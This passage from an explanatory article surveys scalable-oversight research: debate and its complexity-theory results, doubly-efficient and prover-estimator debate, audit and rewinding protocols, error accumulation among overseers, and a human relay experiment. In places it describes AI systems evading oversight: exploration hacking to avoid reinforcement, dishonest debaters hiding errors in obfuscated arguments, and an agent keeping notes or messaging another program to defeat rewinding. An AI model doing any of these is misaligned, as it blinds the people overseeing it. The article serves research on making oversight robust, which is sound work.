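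This argument assumes that P and PSPACE differ in the case of debate, but it doesn't need that assumption for HCH, because HCH reaches EXP, which provably differs from P. A trained network might store facts in its weights that no fast algorithm could work out, but this possibility doesn't help much, because the training run that has to find those weights is also a physical process.

Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy. "Polynomial time" stands for what people can do, so the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible.

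This reply weakens the objection, but if the classes are only an analogy, the PSPACE result doesn't guarantee anything about real debaters either. Rohin Shah made the same point in July 2020 in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, writing that trained models won't reach the lowest possible loss and people can't solve arbitrary polynomial-time problems. He still considered the theorems a worthwhile check, much like a proof that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under idealized conditions.

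Hubinger agreed that arguments about equilibrium strategies need not carry over to real models, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news. In his view, researchers therefore have to find guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

An honest debater that plays almost perfectly may still lose many debates. If it finds a winning move 99% of the time and has to make 50 moves, it will make at least one mistake in about 40% of debates. One mistake can lose a debate, but only if the opponent notices it. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play, in which a model trains by debating copies of itself, will find approximately optimal strategies and stay close to them. But they also warn that debaters that have become honest might forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to a debater that tries one.

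*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that the debaters don't forgo substantial reward, which is a weaker condition than optimal play. One threat to this is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The sketch also needs a form of debate in which nobody can win with a false argument that is too hard to refute.

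### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 so that the honest debater would no longer need exponential time. They consider tasks that a person could do by following written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Following the instructions, a reviewer searches for studies, judges which have clear methodological flaws, discards those, and runs a statistical analysis on the rest.

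If the whole task takes *T* steps, the honest debater may use only about *T* log *T* steps, and must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of a million steps, that limit is about 20 million steps. The judge is a fast procedure that can ask a person questions, and the aim is to ask as few as possible.

Both ways of finding one wrong step in a million meet these conditions, provided that the person always gives the same answer to the same question. If the debaters repeatedly halve the run, the judge's time is proportional to *S* log *T*, where *S* is the memory the task needs. If Alice writes out the whole run and Bob names a wrong step, the judge's time is proportional to *ℓ* log *T*, where *ℓ* is the length of one question to the person. Either way, the dispute comes down to a single step, so the number of human judgements is constant, and a person would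 see no more of a thousand-page contract than of a ten-page one.

During training, people answer only the judge's questions, because the debaters predict what a person would say at all other steps. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debates without people. The user accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree

Two people may judge the same study differently, and so may one person on different days. A dishonest Alice could exploit this by picking whichever plausible judgement suits her at each step. The protocol for varying judgements therefore requires her to state a probability, for example that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a study. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most 0.75, they continue as if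 a person had seen a flaw. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the outcome.

If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people that one question and compares Alice's probability with the share of them who see a flaw.

The number of people the judge has to ask depends on how sensitive the final result is to changes in their answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*: if no judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* times that amount. The judge needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*². If *K* stays the same, this number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but with the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million judgements for a single disputed step. A more careful proof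 could probably reduce this a lot.

*K* may also be large. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. If the chance that a person accepts each clause drops from 100% to 99.99%, the chance that all 1,000 pass drops to about 90%. *K* is therefore about 1,000 and *K*² about a million, so asking about every clause would take less work than the protocol. The instructions can avoid this by having several people judge each clause and using the majority answer. Small changes in the probabilities then hardly affect the result, provided most people agree about each clause.

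### What feasible debaters still can't do

Doubly-efficient debate applies only if there is an argument of polynomial length that a person could have checked from beginning to end. Alice may come up with the argument herself. In the caffeine example, she could propose the research plan and justify it, then carry it out. If the task is to find a satisfying assignment, she has to find one first, and the time limits don't cover that search. But a powerful system might reach its answers through long computations that no person could follow at any length, and the theorems don't cover those.

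The original theorem does cover many such computations, because its debaters can explore exponentially large trees. But when both debaters have that much power, a dishonest one may be able to write, in polynomial time, a flawed argument that takes the honest one exponential time to refute. Safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some intermediate kind of debate avoids the problem. They later proposed prover-estimator debate, which avoids it for arguments that are stable under small errors.

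Their debaters also have to predict human judgements very accurately. Even an honest model may not be able to do this for kinds of judgement it has rarely seen.

### Learning from verdicts

In a November 2026 paper, Lechner and colleagues argue that if no machine can solve the hardest PSPACE problems, perhaps the theory should not be about them. As far as anyone knows, a classical or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine, so even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. AI systems' advantage over people may therefore lie mainly in what they have learned, and Lechner and colleagues want to put learning at the centre of research on scalable oversight.

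In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer names an answer and defends it against a Responder, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know which judges are possible but not which one they face. They see what the judge concluded but never find out whether an answer was right. The researchers ask how many wrong answers the Proposer will give in total. For debaters who cooperate and don't use randomness, the best possible guarantee on this total equals the "debate learning dimension", defined using the tree of all possible debates and verdicts.

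A small example shows why a correct judge isn't enough. In every round, the Proposer answers the same yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. If it uses the sound argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the Responder says, but if it uses the empty one, the judge believes whatever the Responder says. At first, the Proposer doesn't know which answer is right or which argument is sound, so it has four combinations of answer and argument to try. It sticks with a combination until it loses.

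Suppose the Responder's goal is to minimize the number of debates it loses in the worst case. The Proposer may start with the right combination, in which case the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. All strategies are therefore equally good by this standard, even always agreeing with the Proposer. But with probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. A Responder that always agrees then lets the Proposer win every round, so the Proposer never learns the right answer.

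The problem disappears if a loss counts against the Responder only when it could have won. The Responder then always contradicts the Proposer, who loses with every combination except the right one and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average. This is a sensible correction to the usual scoring, but Lechner and colleagues show that it isn't always enough. In another example, the possible judges agree about the right answer to every question except one. Cooperating debaters need to learn only that answer, so they make at most one mistake, but opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even under the corrected scoring.

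Cooperation has a drawback that the mistake counts don't include. Debate appeals to safety researchers because it is supposed to work even if neither debater cares about the truth. If the debaters have to share the goal of learning the right answers, someone first has to make sure that they do. Cooperating debaters are also sensitive to a faulty judge, since *k* wrong verdicts can lead to a number of wrong answers proportional to *k* times the debate learning dimension.

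### Human judgement as an oracle

Doubly-efficient debate treats a person's judgement as an oracle and can treat search results or camera images the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this makes the judgements right by definition.

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes, but the theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't. IP is the class of problems for which a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins.

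Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE turns the judge's check into a polynomial. "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* · *y*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. These expressions give the right results for 0 and 1, but they also have values for 7 or 1,000. If the system makes a false claim, it has to defend a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the judge will probably expose the lie by asking about a random number. This method only works if the check is written out in full. If part of the check is "a person accepts this clause if *x* is true", nobody can say what the person would decide if *x* were 7.

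No proof can avoid this for every oracle. Suppose a contract template has 100 optional clauses, so it can produce 2¹⁰⁰ contracts, and someone claims that a person would object to none of them. An algorithm with polynomial memory can check this claim by asking the person about each contract in turn, but a polynomial-time judge with a single untrusted system can't. If exactly one contract is bad, a judge who picks a million at random has a chance of about one in 10²⁴ of finding it. The system won't point it out, and it can describe the other contracts exactly as it would if the template were harmless.

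In a debate, Bob names the bad contract and the judge asks the person about it once. A second, opposed system therefore helps a lot when judgement is an oracle, even though one system is enough for PSPACE without an oracle.

The PCP theorem also does not relativize. It shows that a system can encode a proof so that a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits has some chance of noticing a mistake.

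The results about chains and trees survive, because their proofs never look inside an overseer's reasoning. The simulating algorithms run each overseer step by step. If an overseer asks the oracle something, the algorithm asks the oracle the same question and carries on with the answer. In the other direction, an overseer who carries out one step of a Turing machine can ask the machine's question for it. Chains and trees of polynomial and exponential depth therefore still match the same classes as before, if all of these classes have the same oracle and may ask it only questions of polynomial length. (Overseers have no time to write longer ones.)

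### Doing without a second system

Debate needs one debater to argue for the right answer and to be as capable as its opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi wrote *How to Avoid Debate* because they doubt this is realistic. A single-system protocol doesn't need optimal play to be safe, because an incompetent system fails to convince the judge, but its lack of skill doesn't make the judge accept a false answer.

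Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such protocol can be efficient for every task with an oracle. If the result depends on every single judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the task. They call it *ε*-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the judgements are wrong. (A wrong judgement may change which questions come later. The answers to those later questions count as wrong only if they are wrong for the new questions.)

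Their simplest protocol works like an audit:

1. The system writes down every question the task would put to a person, with the person's answers, and sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
2. The system proves that, given these answers, the instructions lead to the listed questions and the claimed result. This part involves no human judgement, so standard cryptographic proofs work.
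3. The judge picks some entries at random and puts those questions to a real person.

If the task is 1%-robust and the result is false, more than 1% of the listed answers must be false. If the judge checks 300 answers at random, the chance of missing every false one is less than 5%. For an *ε*-robust task, the judge needs a number of checks proportional to 1/*ε*, however long the list is.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn means little. Asking several people each question can make a task more robust, but this works better for some tasks than for others. Suppose nine people judge each of the 1,000 clauses in a contract, and one clause is so bad that all nine reject it. To make the contract look acceptable, a dishonest system has to falsify only five of the 9,000 judgements. A judge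 who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five must check more than 4,000, which is more work than reading every clause once. An opposing debater would name the bad clause. Random checks suit tasks whose result reflects many judgements at once, such as estimating how many customer complaints are justified.

A single question is enough for a different kind of oracle, one whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. The judge can compare the system's claims with the oracle at one random point, much as in Shamir's proof. Any database can be put in this form, so a judge could check a system that has consulted a large one. Human judgement can't be put in this form, for the same reason that Shamir's proof fails for it.

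A follow-up, *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), develops proofs that the system can write without exchanging messages with the judge and extend as its computation continues. The proofs are secure only if a certain lattice problem is hard.

### Rewinding the system

The fingerprint stops the system from adapting its list to the judge's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same without cryptography. The judge can control the computer that runs the AI model, so the judge can save the model's state and restore it later.

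In their protocol, the system works out its list but doesn't send it. The judge then saves the system's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The system can't remember the first question, so its answer to the second can't depend on it. Its answers to all possible questions are therefore fixed, as if it had written the list down. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same idea, but uses separate copies of a debater instead of restoring one.

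(The real list is in an error-correcting code, as in Drucker's debates, so a few random entries are enough to check that the claimed result follows from the answers.)

One reason to avoid cryptography is that AI research has cast doubt on some of its assumptions. Guan and colleagues point to a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem whose difficulty protects much internet traffic. The algorithm works only if AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis are correct, and these were still under review when Guan and colleagues wrote. Their protocol is secure even against a system with unlimited computing power.

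The comparison of protocols below ignores constant and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of rounds of questions, where later rounds depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Main conditions | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgements | One debater is honest and capable | Constant |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | The same, with sensitivity *K* | *K*² |
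| Single system with fingerprints | Robust task, secure cryptography | 1/*ε* |
| Single system without cryptography | Robust task | *d*/*ε* |
| Single system with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial oracle, secure cryptography | 1 |
| Rewinding | Robust task, no outside memory | 1/*ε* |

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task that resembles an experiment by Irving and colleagues. The oracle is a simple image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and guesses which digit it is. The task is to decide whether most of its guesses, each based on different pixels, favour a given digit. The number of guesses ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). At every size, the judge checked a median of about 76 guesses and had at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

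That number is so low because the task is very robust. A rough calculation from the error rate suggests that about 30% of the guesses could have been wrong without changing the majority. For a 1%-robust task, the same certainty would take nearly 2,800 checks. The oracle was also a program that always gives the same answer to the same question, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protocol would work with people in that role.

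Computing time is less favourable than the number of questions. Before the first run, the judge has to process a full description of the task once, which takes about as long as carrying it out. After that, checking a result is faster than working it out directly only above about seven million guesses. At 67 million guesses, checking takes about an eighth of the time. The system itself needs about 60 times as long as the task alone. The extra computing may still be worthwhile if people make the judgements, because their time costs far more than a computer's.

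Rewinding fails if the system has any memory that the judge doesn't restore. An AI agent that can save notes to a file could write down the judge's first question, then read the note after the rewind and adapt its second answer. It could do the same by messaging another program that keeps running. The judge therefore has to restore everything the system can write to, or cut off its access. This is easy for a model that only answers questions, but much harder for an agent that works with files, websites and other agents.

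## What happens when overseers make mistakes?

In a chain, a single mistake can spoil every later step, so the risk grows with the chain's length. In a tree, correct answers can outvote wrong ones, but only if the overseers' conclusions don't depend on every answer and the overseers don't all make the same mistakes. A dishonest system can also put an error where nobody can find it. The newest debate protocols therefore accept only arguments that would still hold if they contained a few errors.

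### How errors add up

Suppose each overseer in a chain of 1,000 makes a mistake with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that none of them makes a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each overseer's probability of a mistake would have to fall to about 0.001%.

If the overseers pass on only a "yes" or "no", two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right about 57% of the time. That is not much better than a coin toss, and after 5,000 steps the difference is negligible.

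A tree can do much better than this, or just as badly. If the top overseer takes the majority of 101 independent answers that are each right only 60% of the time, its verdict is right about 98% of the time. But suppose the question is whether a formula is true for all values of 10 Boolean variables. If it is, all 1,024 leaves should return "true", and one mistaken "false" makes the verdict wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% per leaf, the tree then gets the right answer only about 36% of the time.

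Alternating "there is" and "for all" doesn't necessarily protect against mistakes. If a true formula has 20 alternating variables and only one value works at each "there is", its truth depends on 1,024 of its roughly one million leaves. A mistake at any of those 1,024 changes the result unless another mistake cancels it.

In a debate about such a formula, the judge looks at only one leaf, so an unpredictable mistake does harm only 0.1% of the time. But if the debaters can predict where the judge will make mistakes, the debater who should lose will steer the debate toward those leaves. Under optimal play, the debate then gives the same verdict as the full tree would with all the judge's mistakes included.

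### Asking more than once

The simplest remedy is to have several overseers do the same work and take the majority answer. In the chain of 1,000 steps, three overseers could carry out each step, each starting from the majority answer to the previous step. A wrong answer then gets through only if two of the three err at the same step, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Over the whole chain, the probability is about 0.3%, for three times the work.

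Voting only at the end is far less efficient. Each chain with yes-or-no messages is right only 57% of the time, so it takes about 150 separate chains to get the final answer right 95% of the time.

The version that takes less work relies on giving the three overseers at each level the same three answers. If each overseer instead consulted three new overseers, who each did the same, the work would triple at every level. A tree of depth 10 with two questions per overseer has 1,024 leaves, but about 60 million if every overseer asks each question three times.

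In amplification, one trained model answers all the questions, which avoids this growth. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it three times achieves nothing.

### How much noise can a formula tolerate?

Complexity theorists have worked out exactly how unreliable the parts of a tree can be while computation stays reliable. In their model, each gate combines *k* answers and gives the wrong output with probability *ε*, independently of the other gates. The gates form a formula, a tree in which each gate's output goes to at most one other gate. Computation counts as reliable if every Boolean function has a formula whose chance of error stays below some fixed number under 50%, however many inputs the function has.

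John von Neumann started this work in the 1950s, as Evans and Schulman (2003) recount in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. He alternated computation layers with error-correction layers, which take the majority of three copies, and showed that this works for error rates below 0.73%.

The majority gates in the correcting layers make mistakes too. If each of a gate's three inputs is wrong with probability *a*, the output is wrong with probability

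*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*a*² − 2*a*³).

For *ε* = 1%, a layer of these gates reduces the error rate from 10% to 3.7%, the next layer reduces it to 1.4%, and further layers bring it close to 1%. For *ε* = 20%, the first layer raises the error rate from 10% to 22%, and later layers push it towards 50%.

Three-input majority gates can tolerate noise only up to *ε* = 1/6. When the inputs are barely better than chance, a perfect majority gate multiplies their lead over 50% by 1.5, while the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2*ε*. At 1/6, the two effects cancel. Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other design with three-input gates can tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman extended the result to every odd *k*. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title as Hajek and Weller's, found the limit for formulas made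 of two-input NAND gates, which output "false" only if both inputs are true. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) shows that no other two-input gates do better.

| Answers each gate combines | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (no noise is tolerable) |
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 101 | 43.8% |

The first row describes a bare chain, where each overseer receives only one unreliable message. Some information is lost at every step, however small the error rate. To preserve a single bit over a long computation, some overseers have to compare several copies of it.

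Error correction also takes time. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) notes that a reliable formula made of noisy gates has to be deeper than one made of perfect gates, because it needs extra layers to correct errors.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

These theorems assume independent errors. Suppose instead that 10% of questions mislead nine people out of ten, and the other questions mislead nobody. One person is then wrong about 9% of questions, but a majority vote of 101 people does slightly worse, because it is wrong about all the misleading questions, or 10%.

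Human judges share many biases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these biases as highly correlated, both over time and between judges, in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda. AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

Replacing people with AI overseers may make this worse. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), AI systems that share weights, training data and a training process may make more closely correlated mistakes than people do. The paper's forum version adds that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail on hard-to-judge research tasks because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

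*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats random and systematic errors separately. An oversight procedure can overcome random errors by asking enough people, but it also has to be safe where people are systematically wrong, and asking more people doesn't make it safe there.

### Errors that nobody can find

Errors can also be deliberate. A dishonest debater can build an argument around an error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

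One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. Suppose Alice claims that it *is* prime. She picks a number *X* such that the smallest factor is equally likely to be on either side of it, and makes two subclaims:

1. There is no factor below *X*.
2. There is no factor from *X* upwards (apart from the number itself).

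Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he has to guess which one at every split. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number by repeating the process. After 20 splits, there are about a million subclaims, and almost any that the judge checks will be true.

The same trick works for arguments in logic. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Only the first claim is wrong if *A* is false, and only the second if *A* is true. If Bob challenges a claim *C*, Alice picks a new statement *B* and claims both "*B* implies *C*" and "(*B* implies *C*) implies *C*". This splits every false claim into one true and one false claim, and every true claim into two true ones, so there is always exactly one error.

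It isn't enough for Bob to tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees one side present a complicated argument and the other insist that it contains an error but fail to point to one. Checking a few steps doesn't help, because nearly all of the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too.

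Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize the trick with factors, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by debates between people about physics. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and they saw no obvious way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

The PSPACE theorem for debate avoids the problem by giving Bob unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only for problems in MA. For these problems, a polynomial-time judge who may toss coins can check a short proof of a "yes" answer. Experts often have good reasons to be confident but can't write out such a proof for a layperson, because they rely on concepts and intuitions from experience.

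Amplification has a similar weakness. If the overseer splits a question into parts that the model can't answer, the final answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree.

### Hidden errors in a chain

An error can be hard to find even in an argument without branches. Alice could defend her claim about RSA-2048 with a chain in which each overseer tests one number and passes on "no factor so far". One of these reports would be false, but Bob would have to follow the chain for roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps to reach it.

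If Bob can run the whole chain himself and each step has only one right result, Alice can't hide anything, because he can find her first wrong step.

A short chain can still hide an error if its steps are hard to check. Suppose Alice gives a proof of 1,000 statements, claiming that each follows from the one before, and Bob takes a year to check one of them. The conclusion depends on every step being right, so this chain is as fragile as a "for all" tree with 1,000 leaves. An argument is therefore obfuscated only if checking it takes more work than the honest debater can do and a single error can overturn its conclusion.

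Barnes and Christiano point out that random checks are enough for robust arguments, as they are for robust computations. The next two protocols turn this idea into theorems.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), Alice, the prover, splits the question into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show that he is wrong, so Bob doesn't need to find the error himself.

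1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw produces "yes" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. A second random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she predicted its direction, and loses the same amount if she got the direction wrong.
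4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the bottom, Alice supplies the evidence for the remaining claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it. A person judges the evidence, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's last probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would pick the false one only 10% of the time, so he would have a 1% chance of winning after two such rounds. Here he can instead say that exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be it. This gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and implies that the main claim is false, as he said at the start. If Alice picks one subclaim and splits it the same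 way, he gives each of the new ones 99%. The person who judges the last claim will find it true 99% of the time, so Alice can't gain from Bob's estimates on average.

If Bob denies a true claim, an honest Alice can profit by splitting it into subclaims she knows are true. If Bob accepts them, his new probabilities contradict his old one and she collects the difference. If he doubts one, she splits that one in turn, and continues until he accepts the subclaims or a person confirms the one he doubts. Because the stakes rise, this gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

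The proof that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could predict the direction of his errors, the proof adjusts his estimates to correct them. Each adjustment reduces the possible error that remains, so a limited number is enough, and Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But the adjustments require knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry out this construction, and the proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't show that training will find him. This Bob also works only against one particular Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several rounds after each change to her.

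### Stable arguments

Prover-estimator debate can't settle every question that honest debaters understand. If a true claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, Bob, the estimator, can give each one a 90% probability, just as he would if one of them were false. Alice, the prover, has very little to gain from disputing any single estimate, even if she is honest.

She therefore needs a stable argument. Suppose that each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, for any small *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most *ρ* · *ε*, even if the errors are coordinated in the worst possible way. (An earlier version of the paper used a different definition, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake.)

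For example, suppose we conclude that a drug works if most of 900 studies find that it does, and 600 do. To overturn this majority, about 150 of the 600, or a quarter, have to be wrong. If each is wrong with probability *ε*, the chance that so many are wrong is at most 4*ε*, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all of *q* subclaims, *ρ* is *q*, because a single error in a random place is enough to overturn it. If it needs any two of three subclaims, all of which are true, *ρ* is 1.5.

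Unlike von Neumann's analysis, this one allows for correlated errors. Majority votes can shrink independent errors at each level, but coordinated errors can grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level. With *ρ* = 4, coordinated errors in 1 of every 1,024 supporting answers at the bottom can overturn a conclusion five levels up.

The number of debates needed for training grows in the same way. With *d* levels, an honest Alice may earn only about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), so it takes roughly *ρ*ᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. For ten levels, this is about a million debates when *ρ* = 4, but only about 58 when *ρ* = 1.5. Ordinary debate in which Bob picks one of three subclaims at random at each level would need 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

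Bob's computation also grows in proportion to *q* · 2³𐞥 · *d*², because he has to consider every combination of answers. For three subclaims, the factor 2³𐞥 is 512, but for ten it is about a billion. The computation grows further with the precision he needs, which increases as Alice's reward shrinks.

If Alice's argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat her when she is wrong, but he may also defeat her when she is right. The protocol may often reject correct claims for this reason, since AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, an overseer may first have to decide what a vague question means, and evidence collected afterwards can't correct a mistake in that decision. AISI would like a counterpart of von Neumann's theorem that would turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones.

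### Letting chance pick the subclaim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and they continue with it. At the bottom, a person checks whether Alice's last answer is right.

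Bob picks subclaims with different probabilities, based on weights chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. It equals the *ρ* in prover-estimator debate.

Suppose a conclusion needs one assumption and at least five of nine studies to be right, and Alice says that all ten are. The assumption gets a weight of 1 and each study gets 1/5, for a total of 2.8. Bob therefore picks the assumption with probability 36% and each study with probability 7%. If Alice's conclusion is false, either the assumption is wrong or at least five of the studies are. In both cases, Bob has at least a 36% chance of picking an error.

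In general, he follows an error down one level with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. For ten levels and *ρ* = 1.5, about 170 debates are enough to catch it with 95% certainty. For *ρ* = 4, it takes about three million. (Random checks of robust computations use a simpler version of this method, with equal weights.)

Bob never has to know which subclaims are true, only how they support the conclusion. Hiding an error from him is therefore pointless. This also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate:

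| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate probabilities | Measure sensitivity, pick at random |
| Guarantee | Right for most questions | Holds for each question |
| Best strategy for Bob | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same against any Alice |
| An honest Alice needs | A stable argument and answers to its subclaims | The same |

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because no other protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better on any particular argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and all the final questions are different, any reliable check needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ judgements, including those that Bob predicts for himself. With far fewer, there is always some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion and that the check would probably miss. Doubly-efficient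 debate needs just one judgement by a real person, but only because its debaters work through the entire argument.

To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE for this purpose.

Their guarantee also assumes that the person at the bottom is always right. If this person errs 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 82% chance of losing at least one of 170 debates. Deciding each final question by a majority vote of three independent people reduces this to about 5%. But if people share a mistaken belief, a dishonest Alice can build her argument on it, and adding debates or judges won't expose her. AISI lists protection against such arguments as an open problem.

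### Overseeing a much stronger model in steps

Errors also accumulate if trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then helps to oversee an even stronger one. Engels treats each step as a contest between overseer and overseen and assumes that oversight works only if every step succeeds. The overall probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities for each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between the models in each contest but also adds opportunities to fail.

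The best number of steps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose ratings work as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. If being the overseer adds 400 points, Engels's formula gives a success rate of 9% for one step, 33% for four steps and 9% for twenty. If neither role has an advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1% of the time.

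Engels also applied the formula to four test settings. The predicted success rate generally fell as the gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, it ranged from 9% to 52% with the best number of steps. The 52% came from a setting where random guessing succeeds half the time.

These predictions treat the steps as independent, but Engels notes that one step may affect the chance of errors in the next. If an overseer approves an untrustworthy model, that model becomes the overseer in the next step.

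## What have experiments with people and language models shown?

Splitting a task has helped people and language models when the parts were fairly independent and someone already knew a good way to split it. On tasks that must be done step by step, teams of AI agents have done worse than single agents. Few experiments compare chains with trees directly, and even fewer test whether a weak judge catches errors.

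### Programming in relay

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a chain of people that they and others at Ought set up in autumn 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require a short program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed on their code and a shared document with notes to someone who had not seen the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

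The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, in ten-minute turns, which averages 72 minutes or about seven turns per problem. One person could often have solved a problem in that time, but Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison. The effort was also spread unevenly, with only 25 problems getting more than five players, and the players had little practice at working this way.

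One participant recalled opening documents with ten pages of notes and no clear next step. Sometimes reading them took the whole ten minutes. In the delegation model, these messages were too long for the next overseer. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

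The longest chain in the relay had 41 players. One wrong line of code survived until the end because nobody could find it in a large program in ten minutes. Project Euler checks answers automatically, a safeguard that most oversight problems lack, so the players could tell that the answer was wrong but not where the mistake was.

### Trees of human judges

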